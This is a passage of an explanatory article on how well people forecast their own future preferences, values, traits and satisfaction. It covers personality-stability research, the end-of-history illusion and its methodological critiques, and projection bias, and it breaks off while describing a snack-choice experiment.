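# How accurately people predict their own future preferences and values

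## What is being predicted, and how much people change

A self-forecast is a person's prediction of their own future preferences, values, traits, feelings or behaviour. People rely on self-forecasts whenever they make long-term commitments, such as marrying or writing instructions for medical care they may need in old age. Psychologists and economists test these forecasts by comparing what people predict about themselves with what they later report or do.

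A 26-year-old medical graduate who accepts a place in surgical training makes several predictions about herself. She expects to keep liking operating more than other medical work, which is a preference, meaning a ranking or liking of options. She expects achievement to matter to her as much at 40 as it does now. Achievement is a value, a general principle that a person holds important. She expects to stay calm and orderly. Calmness and orderliness are traits, which Bleidorn, Hopwood and colleagues (2021), in *Personality Trait Stability and Change*, define as relatively enduring patterns of thought, feeling, striving and behaviour that distinguish people from one another. She also imagines how content she will be after a long shift, which is a feeling, an emotional state at a particular time. Finally, she expects to study in the evenings, which is behaviour.

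She can be right about one of these and wrong about another. At 40 she may still value achievement but find surgery boring, because many careers serve the same value. Or she may still prefer surgery to everything else but be miserable, because her feelings depend on colleagues and working hours she could not have known about at 26. Behaviour depends on opportunity and self-control as well as wishes. Evidence that people predict their feelings badly is therefore weak evidence about how well they predict their values.

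### Scoring a forecast

In the simplest design, researchers ask people to predict how they will answer a question some years later, then ask them the question at that time. The error is the forecast minus the later answer. The average error shows whether the group tended to forecast too high or too low. The average size of the errors, ignoring direction, shows how far off people typically were. The correlation between forecasts and later answers shows whether people who forecast higher scores than others also ended up with higher scores.

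Directional change is the later score minus the earlier one, so rises and falls offset each other in an average. Absolute change is the size of that difference, ignoring its sign, so rises and falls both add to the average.

A forecast also needs a baseline for comparison. The usual one is the no-change baseline, the forecast that a person will give exactly the same answer later as now. It takes no effort to produce, and a forecaster who can't beat it has added no information to the present answer.

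In the invented example below, four people rate from 0 to 10 how much they like living in a big city. Each person predicts their own rating in ten years, and a friend of each person predicts it too. The column of present ratings also serves as the no-change baseline.

| | Answer now | Own forecast | Friend's forecast | Answer ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
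| Cleo | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Dev | 7 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Average signed error | 0 | 0 | +2 | |
| Average absolute error | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | |
| Correlation with later answer | 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.00 | |

The four people's own forecasts were each off by two points, four times the average miss of the no-change baseline. Because these errors cancel out, the average signed error is zero, and the forecasts would look unbiased to a researcher who checked only that number. The friends' forecasts were also off by two points each, but always in the same direction, and they ranked the four people correctly. Anyone who knew about this bias could make the friends' forecasts perfect by subtracting two points.

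The baseline's correlation is 0.99 only because the people who liked cities more than the others did at the start still did at the end. Any forecast that stays near the present answer will have a similarly high correlation. A harder test correlates each person's predicted change with their actual change. On this test, the friends' predictions still score 1.00, while people's predictions about themselves score about −0.45.

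### When the questionnaire moves and the person does not

A person's answers to the same question can differ even if the person hasn't changed. They may read the question differently, or hesitate between a 4 and a 5 and choose differently each time. Psychologists treat each score as a true level plus random error. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in scores between people that comes from differences in their true levels. One estimate, test-retest reliability, comes from asking the same people the same questions twice, far enough apart that they forget their answers but close enough together that real change is unlikely.

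Measurement error can make people appear to have changed a lot when they have not. If a questionnaire has reliability *r*, and scores differ between people with standard deviation *s*, then the difference between two scores of people who have not changed has a standard deviation of *s*√(2(1 − *r*)). When *r* is 0.70, this is 0.77 *s*, and if the errors follow a normal distribution, the average unchanged person appears to have moved by about 0.6 *s* in one direction or the other. These errors cancel in the signed average, so they inflate absolute change but have little effect on directional change in raw points.

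The correction uses the short-interval retest to estimate how much scores change through noise alone. Researchers subtract the variance that noise produces, 2(1 − *r*)*s*², from the variance of the observed changes, where *r* is the retest correlation and *s* is the standard deviation of scores. The remainder estimates how much people differ in real change. To correct a long-interval correlation, they divide it by the short-interval one. If scores correlate 0.49 over ten years and 0.70 over two weeks, the corrected ten-year correlation is 0.49/0.70, or 0.70. Noise also limits forecasts, because even a person who knew her true later level exactly would miss her later answer by the random error in it.

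### Personality over years and decades

Most of the long-term evidence concerns the Big Five traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Researchers measure both average change, which is the difference in a group's mean score between two times, and rank-order stability, which is the correlation between people's scores at those times. If everyone became more conscientious by the same large amount, average change would be large even though rank-order stability was perfect. Average change would be zero and rank-order stability low if people merely swapped places.

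Bleidorn and colleagues put rank-order stability at 0.4 to 0.6 over ten years, and at around 0.2 over thirty years or more. At 0.5, people who now score one standard deviation above the average will score, on average, half a standard deviation above it in ten years. Change from one year to the next seems to be very small. Replication Index's *Personality Over Time* (2021), a post on the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog, reanalyses early retest studies and estimates one-year stability at 0.96. If the same proportion were lost every year, stability would be about 0.65 after ten years, roughly 0.3 after thirty and less than 0.1 after 63. According to Scientific American's *A Long-Running Study Finds People's Characters Don't Remain Fixed*, researchers in Scotland approached 635 people aged 77 who had taken part in a study as teenagers. They found "hardly any relationship" between traits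 at 14 and at 77, in the words quoted by the World Economic Forum's *Our personalities change beyond recognition from 14 to 77* (2017). The study was small, but its result is less surprising than it sounded, because a slow, steady loss would produce much the same figure. It is uncertain whether the loss is steady, and Schimmack doubts that it is.

*Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis with rank-order data on 178,503 people, found that personality stability rises through early life but shows little sign of rising further after 25. Earlier reviews had placed the peak near 60. The newer finding suggests that a 26-year-old is about as well placed as a 50-year-old to forecast her own traits.

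On average, personality changes mostly in ways people welcome. Young adults become more emotionally stable, more conscientious and more agreeable. The 2022 meta-analysis found slightly less total change over a lifetime than earlier work had suggested, but a larger increase in emotional stability.

*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study to compare how much people change with how much the public believes they do. The researchers asked 887 US adults to rate how much each of 25 characteristics changes in the population between the ages of 15 and 90, on a scale from 0 to 11. The Big Five personality traits averaged 5.4, and respondents rated them, as a group, as less changeable than health, finances, social life and other psychological characteristics such as self-esteem. The researchers then estimated the average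 change over a lifetime from eight panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, covering 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. Between 15 and 90, extraversion fell by 0.78 of a standard deviation, openness by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48 and agreeableness by 0.22. Life satisfaction, which respondents thought far more changeable than the Big Five, fell by 0.51.

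The public's ratings of how much 24 characteristics change correlated 0.59 with the measured net changes, but the public ranked all five traits too low. When the comparison included only the American panels, it ranked 60 to 80% of the traits too low. Ratings on an 11-point scale cannot be converted to standard deviations, so the study cannot show that people underestimate trait change in absolute terms. Respondents were also judging change in the population rather than in themselves. People expect even less change in themselves than in others, as work on the end-of-history illusion would suggest.

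Wright and colleagues also added up the yearly changes in the average regardless of direction, and by this measure conscientiousness moved 1.91 standard deviations over a lifetime. This figure needs caution because the sum counts sampling error in each year's estimate as change. It also doesn't measure how much individuals change. In a referee's report published in Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File*, Aaron Peikert pointed out that if half the population rises by one standard deviation and half falls by one, the average stays the same even though everyone has changed a good deal. He added that unreliable questionnaires exaggerate how much individuals change but understate the change in the average, because noise inflates the standard deviation in which researchers express it. In response, Wright and colleagues corrected for reliability, which made the changes somewhat larger and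 left their order almost intact. They did not estimate individual trajectories.

### Do self-reports exaggerate development?

Nearly all these data come from people describing themselves, and people may describe themselves more flatteringly as they age. *Age differences in personality traits and social desirability* (Ausmees, Kandler and colleagues, 2022) compared self-ratings with ratings by people who knew the person well, in Estonian, German and Czech samples totalling 5,624 people. Age differences were smaller in the informants' ratings. Another referee of the 2026 paper argued from this that real change might be closer to what the public believes. Wright and colleagues replied that informants' ratings showed smaller age differences for 17 of the narrower traits in that study but not for 13 others, and that the rise in conscientiousness looked the same in both kinds of ratings.

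Both parties relied on comparisons of older with younger people, which cannot show whether anyone changed. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* reports that studies following both self-ratings and informants' ratings over time are rare and their results inconsistent. The largest study it describes assessed 1,630 older adults three times, about six and a half years apart, and found strong agreement between the two. *In your eyes only?* compared more than 10,000 people aged 14 to 29 and found that others saw broadly the same maturing that people reported in themselves, though its timing and size differed. The direction of change therefore looks real, but self-reports probably overstate its size somewhat for some traits.

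Schimmack raises a different objection in Replication Index's *Personality Development is in the Eye of the Beholder*. In the German panel, people of all ages shifted by about the same small amount between 2005 and 2013, around 0.1 to 0.2 of a standard deviation. Ageing should affect the young and the old differently, so he attributes the shift to the period rather than to ageing. Statistics alone cannot separate the effects of age, year of birth and period, because a person's age is the current year minus the year of birth. Roemer, Bonner and colleagues point out in *Beyond age and generations* that any attempt to separate them rests on assumptions.

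Whether people change because of ageing or historical events matters less for a self-forecast than for a theory of development. The surgeon in training wants to know what she will be like at 40, and both will have affected her by then. The distinction still matters to her because she can learn about ageing from people who are 40 now, but not about the effects of the next 14 years of history.

### Values and attitudes

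Research on values relies heavily on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguished ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. For example, a person who comes to care more about security will usually care less about stimulation.

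Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and measured nine of the ten values. Rank-order stability averaged 0.44 over the whole period, but it was already only 0.53 over the first year. Few people overhaul their values in a year, so most of the first-year shortfall from 1 is presumably noise. Dividing the 12-year figure by the one-year figure to correct for this gives about 0.83. This overcorrects a little, since some real change happens within a year, but it suggests that people's positions relative to one another on each value are a good deal more stable than the raw 12-year correlation implies.

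Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ordering of the nine values in 2008 with their ordering in 2020, which is closer to what someone needs to know to predict their own values. The median correlation was 0.70. For a quarter of the respondents it was below 0.47, and Millennials, the youngest group, had the least stable orderings.

Average change was also greatest among the Millennials, who came to care more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security and less about stimulation and power. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two German panels that ran for 18 and 26 years, and found change in all the broad groups of values up to the age of 40. As people aged, they cared more about looking after others and keeping order, and less about personal success and power. It is less clear how long values keep changing.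 *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, by Smallenbroek and Stanciu, analysed 10,860 people from the Dutch panel that Leijen and colleagues used, and found that change continued into late adulthood.

Noise is a more serious problem when measuring changes in political and social attitudes, because a changed answer may not last. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested two accounts on 183 attitude and behaviour questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The first is that people update their views and the change persists, and the second is that they have settled dispositions and return to them after temporary changes. Researchers can distinguish the two by interviewing the same people three times. Suppose a man answers 2 in the first interview and 4 in the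 second. If he has changed his mind, his third answer should stay near 4. If he has a settled view, his third answer should move back towards 2, and his first answer should predict it about as well as his second. The results were mixed but fitted settled dispositions somewhat better.

*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) disputes the conclusion that lasting change is rare after the early years. It argues that short panels miss the adjustments that follow major life transitions, and it uses six long-running panels to allow for both early imprinting and later change. Preferences can shift within weeks around such transitions. If they are settled between transitions, the average of several past answers should predict the next answer better than the latest one does, so a no-change baseline built on a single answer is too easy for forecasts to beat.

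## The end-of-history illusion

Most people report that they changed more in the past ten years than they expect to change in the next ten. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argued that people of every age underestimate how much their personalities, values and preferences will change, and think they have only recently become the person they will remain. They called this the end-of-history illusion. The paper got a lot of press coverage, and within two weeks a mathematician had objected that much of the effect came from the way the three psychologists scored the answers.

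### Predictions at one age, memories at the next

Quoidbach and colleagues compared predictions by people aged *a* with recollections by people aged *a* + 10, which was quicker than collecting forecasts and checking them ten years later. For example, a 30-year-old predicts how much she will change between 30 and 40, and a 40-year-old reports how much he changed between the same ages. If both groups are accurate and live through similar decades, their answers should agree on average. Matching the ages matters because people change less as they get older, so a 30-year-old who expects less change in her thirties than she remembers from her twenties may be correct.

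For the personality study, the researchers recruited 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a French television programme about happiness. Four in five were women. Everyone rated their current personality on a ten-item questionnaire covering the Big Five traits. Some, chosen at random, then filled it in as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to in ten years' time. For each person, the researchers averaged the absolute change between the two sets of ratings across the five traits.

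People predicted less change than those ten years older recalled. The standardised regression coefficient was 0.14. With groups of similar size, that means a gap of nearly 0.3 of a standard deviation, and it was about the same at all ages. In a second study, 2,717 people rated the importance of Schwartz's ten values, and the gap was much larger, with a coefficient of 0.46, or about 0.9 of a standard deviation. In a third, 7,130 people named their best friend and their favourite type of music, holiday, food and hobby, and said whether each had been the same ten years ago or would be the same in ten years. The coefficient was 0.19. For both values and preferences, the gap narrowed with age but remained among people over 50.

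These comparisons rely on people's memories of how much they have changed. If people exaggerate past change, their forecasts could still be right. Quoidbach and colleagues ran the preference study partly to address this problem, since people probably remember who their best friend was better than they remember how outgoing they were. They also looked at 3,808 adults in a panel study, Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), who had described their personalities in 1995–96 and again in 2004–06. The panel used a different questionnaire, so they compared intraclass correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores agree and would be 1 if nobody changed. The correlation was 0.52 for actual change in the panel, 0.51 for recalled change in the French sample and 0.65 for predicted change. They concluded that people remember fairly accurately how much they have changed but underestimate how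 much they will change.

That conclusion is weaker than the figures suggest, and not only because the questionnaires and nationalities differed. The panel members gave their two sets of ratings about nine years apart, so each set contains its own random error. The French participants gave both ratings in one sitting, so the same mood or reading of a word would affect both. Quoidbach and colleagues did not correct for this difference. If the panel's questionnaire had a short-interval retest correlation of 0.80, the correction described earlier would raise 0.52 to 0.65, which equals the figure for predicted change. The forecasts would then have been about right, and participants recalling their past would have exaggerated how much they had changed.

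### Expected change and the expected size of a change

The mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, called the scoring "a somewhat subtle mistake, but a bad mistake" on his blog. Baguley (2013), in *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion*, explains the problem with an example. Suppose a man scores 50 on an extraversion scale from 0 to 100. He expects to change by 15 points over the next ten years but has no idea whether he will become more or less outgoing, so he may end up at 35 or 65. If a researcher asks him for a single prediction, his best answer is the average, 50. The researcher subtracts his present score from his prediction and records that he expects no change.

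In symbols, let *c* be the present score and *X* the later score, which is uncertain, and let E stand for the average over all the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Then

|E(*X*) − *c*| ≤ E|*X* − *c*|

The left side is the size of the expected change, which is 0 for the man in Baguley's example. The right side is the expected size of the change, which is 15 for him. The two are equal only when a person is certain which way any change will go. If the man thought he was twice as likely to become more outgoing as less outgoing, his best prediction would be 55. He would then appear to expect a change of 5 points, although he still expected to move by 15.

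People looking back know which way they changed, so they report the full size of the change, while people looking forward have to average over the possibilities. Even a group of perfect forecasters, under no illusion, would therefore predict less absolute change than people ten years older recalled.

A similar problem affects the questions about favourite foods and best friends. Suppose everyone has a 40% chance of changing each of the five preferences within ten years, and everyone knows it. The best answer to each question is "the same", so people would predict no changes, while those looking back would report two on average. Participants in this study originally answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", but Quoidbach and colleagues explain in their supplement that they reduced the answers to same or different for clarity. On the original scale,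 which let people express doubt, the coefficient was 0.06 instead of 0.19, as one would expect if much of the gap came from treating uncertain answers as certain.

Quoidbach and colleagues had seen part of this difficulty coming. Perhaps, they reasoned, people know they will change but don't feel able to say how. So they asked another 1,163 people simply how much they had "changed as a person over the last 10 years" or would change over the next ten. People again predicted less change than those ten years older reported. This is their best reply to Ellenberg, because someone who expects a big change in an unknown direction can say so. (Another follow-up, in which 613 people answered about both the past and the future, dealt with a different worry, that the two groups had understood the trait words differently.)

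The direct question does not fully settle the matter. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, thought it only partly solved the problem of direction. Some people may answer it by picturing one future self and comparing that self with the present one, which reintroduces the averaging. The question is also too general for the recollections to be checked against anything. Still, people who expect to change as much as they did in the past have no obvious reason to give a lower number for the future, so the result is some evidence that people expect less change, though it does not show that they are wrong to.

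According to Baguley, readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalyzed the raw data and found that the effect largely disappeared in the subset of data sets that allowed a correct analysis. He concluded that the illusion, if it exists, is probably much smaller and more fragile than the paper suggested.

One experiment in the 2013 paper avoids the averaging problem because people can adjust a price for uncertainty. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that she will have gone off a band in ten years should offer about half what she would pay if she were sure of still loving it. Quoidbach and colleagues asked some of 170 American online workers to name their favourite band and say how much they would pay today to see it play in ten years. They offered $129 on average. The others named the band they had liked best ten years earlier and said what they would pay to see it in the coming week. They offered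 $80 on average. The researchers took the 61% difference as a measure of how much people overpay because they expect their tastes to last.

Jarrett objects that the two groups were not in the same position. People thinking about an old favourite knew what the band had done since. Its later albums might have been poor, or they might have already seen it several times. People thinking about a current favourite could still hope for better albums. Any of these might explain a price difference. The study was also small and nobody actually paid, so it is weak evidence that the illusion leads to bad decisions.

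### The same panel, opposite conclusions

Following the same people over time removes the need to rely on memory. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, did this with 2,390 members of the MIDUS panel surveyed in three waves about nine years apart. At the second wave, when their average age was 55, participants rated their current lives, their lives ten years earlier, and the lives they expected to have in ten years, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). Harris and Busseri compared these answers with the same people's ratings of their current lives at the first and third waves.

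Average satisfaction hardly changed, from 7.91 to 7.98 to 7.94. People recalled their earlier satisfaction as 7.45, so they believed it had risen by half a point when it had risen by less than a tenth. They also expected it to rise to 8.20. This optimism came from people under 60. Among those under 50, 56% ended up less satisfied than they had predicted, and only 15% ended up more satisfied. People aged 60 and over tended to expect a decline that did not happen. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people were either accurate or anticipated too much change, contrary to the end-of-history illusion.

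Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, analysed the same panel and concluded the opposite. They compared the size of each person's predicted change with the size of their actual change, and found that the actual changes were larger by about 0.15 points on average. They thought averages had misled Harris and Busseri. They likened the panel to the lifts in a skyscraper, whose average height stays much the same although each one is going up or down.

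Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, replied that they had looked at individuals as well as averages, and that the real disagreement was over absolute and directional change. They argued that it matters whether people change upward or downward, and ran both analyses on their own sample. In absolute terms, people predicted a change of 0.82 points and actually changed by 0.97, much as Quoidbach and colleagues had found. In directional terms, people's predictions were too high by 0.26 points. Both results depended on age.

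| Age at the second wave | Actual minus predicted absolute change | Directional error |
|---|---|---|
| 30s | −0.08 | Expected too much improvement |
| 40s | 0.15 | Expected too much improvement |
| 50s | 0.21 | Expected too much improvement |
| 60s | 0.27 | About right |
| 70 and over | −0.05 | Expected too much decline |

Busseri and Harris were right about the source of the disagreement. The age pattern is also a problem for the original account. In the 2013 studies of values and preferences, the illusion was strongest among the young, but in the panel, people in their thirties did not underestimate absolute change at all.

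Another argument by Busseri and Harris is less convincing. They found that 38% of people had predicted the right amount of absolute change, 36% too little and 26% too much, and concluded that most people did not show the illusion. But one could equally say that 74% did not overestimate, and more of those who were wrong predicted too little than too much. This measure also counts someone as accurate if they expected to rise by two points but fell by two.

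Ellenberg's objection about averaging also still applies, although collecting real outcomes solves the problem of memory. Panel members gave a single predicted rating, so even a perfect forecaster who was unsure which way their rating would move would have predicted less absolute change than occurred.

Harris and Busseri's published figures allow a more useful comparison, between people's forecasts and the assumption that nothing would change. Third-wave ratings correlated 0.52 with second-wave ratings but only 0.36 with the forecasts people made at the second wave. Even first-wave ratings, made some eighteen years before the third wave, correlated more strongly with the outcome (0.45) than the forecasts did. The published means, standard deviations and correlations also imply that the forecasts had a root-mean-square error of about 1.8 points, compared with 1.5 for assuming no change. On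 a harder test, predicted change correlated about 0.19 with actual change. Even that figure is probably too high, because a second-wave rating that happened to be too low would make both the predicted rise and the actual rise look bigger.

So these people would have done better to repeat their present answer. They predicted roughly the right amount of change, but had very little idea who would change or in which direction, so predicting less change would have been more accurate. The best linear forecast from the present rating alone would have moved ratings by only about half a point on average, compared with the 0.82 they predicted. On this evidence, telling people to expect more change in their satisfaction would not improve their forecasts unless they could also tell the direction of the change.

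Life satisfaction is a judgement of how one's life is going, so these results may not carry over to preferences and values. Harris and Busseri themselves suggest that people may see satisfaction as more changeable than character.

### Neglecting decline

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) came closest to a direct test on personality and values in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*. They followed 155 American college students for a year and 203 graduating students from May to September. The students, about 22 years old on average, rated their personality and values at the start and predicted their later ratings. At the end, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their first answers. The graduating students also took a ten-question general knowledge quiz each time.

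Averaged over all the measures, the students predicted much less absolute change than occurred (*d* = −0.72, a gap of about 0.7 of a standard deviation). They also recalled less change than occurred (*d* = −0.51). The gap between predicted and recalled change, which the 2013 studies measured, was the smallest (*d* = −0.18). The students' underestimate of past change fits badly with the earlier finding that people recall the right amount, and even worse with the idea that they exaggerate it.

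The students also predicted more improvement than occurred (*d* = 0.22), though they showed no such bias on average when they looked back. Molouki and colleagues counted rises as improvements because 100 other people, asked how they would feel about rises and falls in each characteristic, welcomed a rise in all five traits and in nine of the ten values. A rise in nearly all the values is a slightly odd kind of improvement, because Schwartz's values compete with one another and someone who gives higher ratings overall may just be using the scale more generously. But the results were similar for personality, and when the graduating students judged for themselves which changes were improvements.

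A person can underestimate absolute change and overestimate improvement at the same time. In the one-year study, about half the students declined overall on the five traits and half improved, by similar amounts. Those who declined had predicted a rise of 3.62 points on a 100-point scale but fell by 12.25, so they overestimated their improvement by nearly 16 points and also underestimated how much they would change in absolute terms. Those who improved had predicted a rise of 7.73 points and rose by 13.07, an error of about 5. Most of the underestimate of change therefore came from people who got worse and hadn't expected to.

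Some of this contrast is arithmetic, because even if all the students had predicted the same modest improvement, those who declined would have made larger errors. The underlying finding is that students on average predicted a rise, while the actual average change on most measures was near zero. Few predicted a decline, and those who did expected a small one.

The students expected to keep improving and overlooked the possibility of getting worse. This differs from the 2013 paper, in which Quoidbach and colleagues suggested that people may be reluctant to imagine changing because they already think well of their personalities, values and tastes. The students' optimism may also be less mistaken over periods longer than four months or a year, since young adults' traits do improve on average. But a 22-year-old making plans still has to consider the chance that their own traits will get worse.

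### How much of the gap is noise?

Random error in questionnaires inflates measured absolute change more than predicted absolute change, because people give their present rating and their forecast in the same sitting. Measured absolute change would therefore be larger than predicted even if everyone predicted their true change perfectly.

Molouki and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much measurement noise matters. The graduating students described their personalities on two questionnaires, one with five items and one with ten. In a separate sample, the two-week retest correlation was 0.795 for the five-item version and 0.923 for the ten-item one. If scores and errors follow a normal distribution, people who had not changed would appear to change by about 0.5 of a standard deviation on the shorter questionnaire and 0.3 on the longer. Participants generally underestimated absolute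 change on every measure in the two studies except the ten-item questionnaire. The same students answered both questionnaires about the same four months, so a real failure to foresee change should have appeared on both. Molouki and colleagues call for a closer look at the discrepancy and do not attribute it to noise, but noise is an obvious possible explanation.

The quiz has the same weakness. The students answered different questions each time, and a student with an even chance of getting any question right would score about 1.8 questions higher or lower the second time, on average, without having learned or forgotten anything. Students can't foresee whether chance will raise or lower their scores, so those who predict about the same score are hardly misjudging themselves.

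In the life-satisfaction panel the gap is small, 0.97 against 0.82. If the underlying changes and the errors have roughly the same shape of distribution, noise could explain the whole gap if the question's short-interval retest correlation is about 0.86 or lower. The correlation for a single question on an 11-point scale may well be that low. Neither side in the dispute corrected for noise.

Noise casts doubt only on the finding that gave the illusion its name, that people predict less change than they go through. It largely cancels out in averages that keep the direction of each change, so it does not explain why the students hoped for too much improvement or why panel members under 60 overestimated their future satisfaction. It also does not explain why people, when asked directly, say they will change less than they have.

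### Memory, culture and general beliefs about change

Studies comparing cultures have mostly compared the change people recall with the change they predict, without following anyone over time. *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021) describes two studies in which Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura compared Americans with Japanese people. The first used existing answers from about 5,000 middle-aged people about their life satisfaction, family relationships, work, health and finances. Both groups reported more past change in satisfaction, family and work than they predicted for the future, but the difference was larger among the Americans.

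In the second study, 794 Japanese and 815 Americans described their personalities now, ten years ago and ten years ahead. The Americans again showed the larger difference between past and future. They also thought less of their past selves. Haas and Omura link this to self-esteem in their summary, *Understanding Personality and Dynamic Life Stories Through a Cultural Lens*, noting that the Americans who thought worse of their past selves tended to think better of themselves now. Young adds that the Americans were more likely to feel they had a clear idea of who they were, and that people who felt this way predicted less change in their personalities.

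Haas and Omura had no data on how much anyone actually changed, so they could not say which nationality's estimates were more accurate. Their results suggest that part of the American difference comes from a story of having overcome a worse past. The panel members who remembered their earlier lives as less satisfying than they had reported at the time also fit that pattern.

Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, also point to memory. In their first study, 76 British students recalled an average change of 1.75 points on a seven-point personality scale over the past ten years and predicted 1.05 for the next ten. For 99 Chinese students at a university in Macau, the figures were 1.20 and 1.17. The two groups predicted about the same amount of change, but the British students remembered more. The British students also felt more distant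 from their past selves, which statistically accounted for part of the difference, while a measure of self-enhancement did not. Guo and Spina suggest that Westerners may overestimate past change, though they could not check this directly.

The British students were about 20, so they were probably right that they had changed more since the age of 10 than they would by 30. The 2013 design guarded against this problem by comparing predictions and reports from people of different ages. Guo and Spina's final study avoids it by asking only about the past year and the next. The 48 British students still reported more change in the past year than they expected in the next, and the 66 Chinese students did not, although the difference between the two groups fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

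People may also expect less change ahead because they know roughly how people develop. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but expected no further rise in the next ten. The researchers point out that this pattern roughly matches the findings of a meta-analysis of personality development.

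People's general beliefs about how much traits change are sometimes wrong. Americans surveyed by Wright and colleagues rated extraversion as the most fixed of 25 characteristics, although it had the largest net change of the Big Five. Anyone who believes that everybody's personality is more or less settled will predict little change in their own, even if they don't think that they in particular have finished developing.

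## Projection bias

Projection bias is people's tendency to overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones. It is similar to the end-of-history illusion, but studies of that illusion cover years, and researchers have struggled to establish how much people really changed. Researchers mostly study projection bias over hours or days, as people get hungry or the weather turns cold, so they can observe choices before and after these changes. Economists also have a formula for the size of the error.

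### The formula

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, proposed that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They wrote this as

ũ(*c*, *s* | *s′*) = (1 − *α*) *u*(*c*, *s*) + *α* *u*(*c*, *s′*)

Here *c* is what the person will consume, which can be any experience from a meal to an illness. *s* is their state at that time, meaning whatever shapes their tastes, such as hunger, mood or past habits, and *s′* is their state now. Utility, *u*(*c*, *s*), is how much they will enjoy *c* in the later state, and *u*(*c*, *s′*) is how much they would enjoy it in their present one. The ũ on the left is their prediction of *u*(*c*, *s*). The weight *α* ranges from 0, where the prediction is correct, to 1, where the person expects to have exactly the tastes they have now, which is the no-change baseline.

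Suppose a hungry woman sees a pastry for $3 and considers buying it to eat just after lunch tomorrow. A pastry is worth $6 to her when she is hungry but only $2 just after lunch. If her *α* is 0.5, she predicts that it will be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6, or $4, so she buys it and ends up $1 worse off. With an *α* below 0.25, she would not buy it. She can also make the opposite mistake if she shops after lunch for a time when she will be hungry. She again predicts a value of $4, so she turns down a $5 pastry that will be worth $6 to her.

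The formula is deliberately simple. It assumes that people correctly foresee what state they will be in and misjudge only how that state will change their tastes. It also uses a single *α* for every kind of state, although someone may be good at imagining thirst and bad at imagining addiction. And it assumes that a full person predicts the tastes of hunger no better than a hungry person predicts the tastes of fullness. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge these last two restrictions. They also mention noise as a possible exception to their claim that people correctly predict the direction in which their tastes will change. People expect to get used to noise, but if anything it irritates them more over time.

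The model treats people as unaware that they are mispredicting, but real people may know that they tend to do so. For example, someone who often buys too much food when hungry can learn to eat before shopping.

### Habits and large purchases

Loewenstein and colleagues used the formula to work out what happens when spending is habit-forming. They assumed that people's enjoyment of a year's spending depends on how far it exceeds the level they are used to, and that this level then moves towards what they just spent. If a man used to spending $30,000 a year spends $40,000 and adjusts halfway, he will be used to $35,000 the next year. Spending $40,000 again will then feel like $5,000 above normal instead of $10,000.

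Spending more today therefore reduces the pleasure that a given amount will bring later. Someone who fully foresaw this would usually start low and spend a little more each year, though a person who starts out with very expensive habits might do better to cut back first. Someone with projection bias foresees only part of this effect because they judge next year's spending partly by today's standard, so they spend too much early on and leave too little for later.

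He also saves less than he planned. When next year comes, he is used to a higher level of spending than he allowed for when he predicted his future enjoyment, so extra money seems more valuable to him in every remaining year. The increase is greatest for that first year, because he had planned to spend less then than in later years, which leaves his spending closest to what he is used to. He therefore shifts spending from later years into that one. This result holds if an extra dollar gains value at an increasing rate as spending falls toward the accustomed level, which economists commonly assume. Loewenstein and colleagues proved it only for a life of three periods. In the same model, he may also retire later than he intended because he comes to value income more.

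These are deductions, and the data on household spending that Loewenstein and colleagues review show little sign of habit formation. They argue that projection bias would hide it, because people who don't foresee a habit won't adjust their spending to allow for it. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Present bias, which gives extra weight to immediate rewards, could equally lead people to save less than they planned. To tell the two apart, Loewenstein and colleagues suggest looking at people whose wealth is declining. Projection bias should lead them to save more than they planned, because their standard is falling, whereas present bias should still lead them to save less.

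Projection bias can lead people to buy durable goods in moments of passing enthusiasm. Suppose a tent costs $250 and will give its owner an average of $2 worth of enjoyment a day for 100 days. That comes to $200, so the tent isn't worth buying. But on a fine spring day a man feels that it would be worth $4 a day, and with an *α* of 0.4 he predicts $2.80 a day, or $280 in all, and buys it. On a wet day he would undervalue the tent and not buy it, but he could still come back for it later. Once he has bought it, he may not be able to return it. People with many chances to buy will therefore tend to buy too much, even if their enthusiasm is below average as often as above it.

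### Hunger, ownership and craving

The best-known experiment is by Read and van Leeuwen (1998). They asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some of the snacks were healthy (apples and bananas) and others were not (crisps and chocolate bars, for example). The researchers approached the workers either late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, or straight after lunch, and told them that the snack would come at one or other of those times. Loewenstein and colleagues report the percentages who chose an unhealthy snack:

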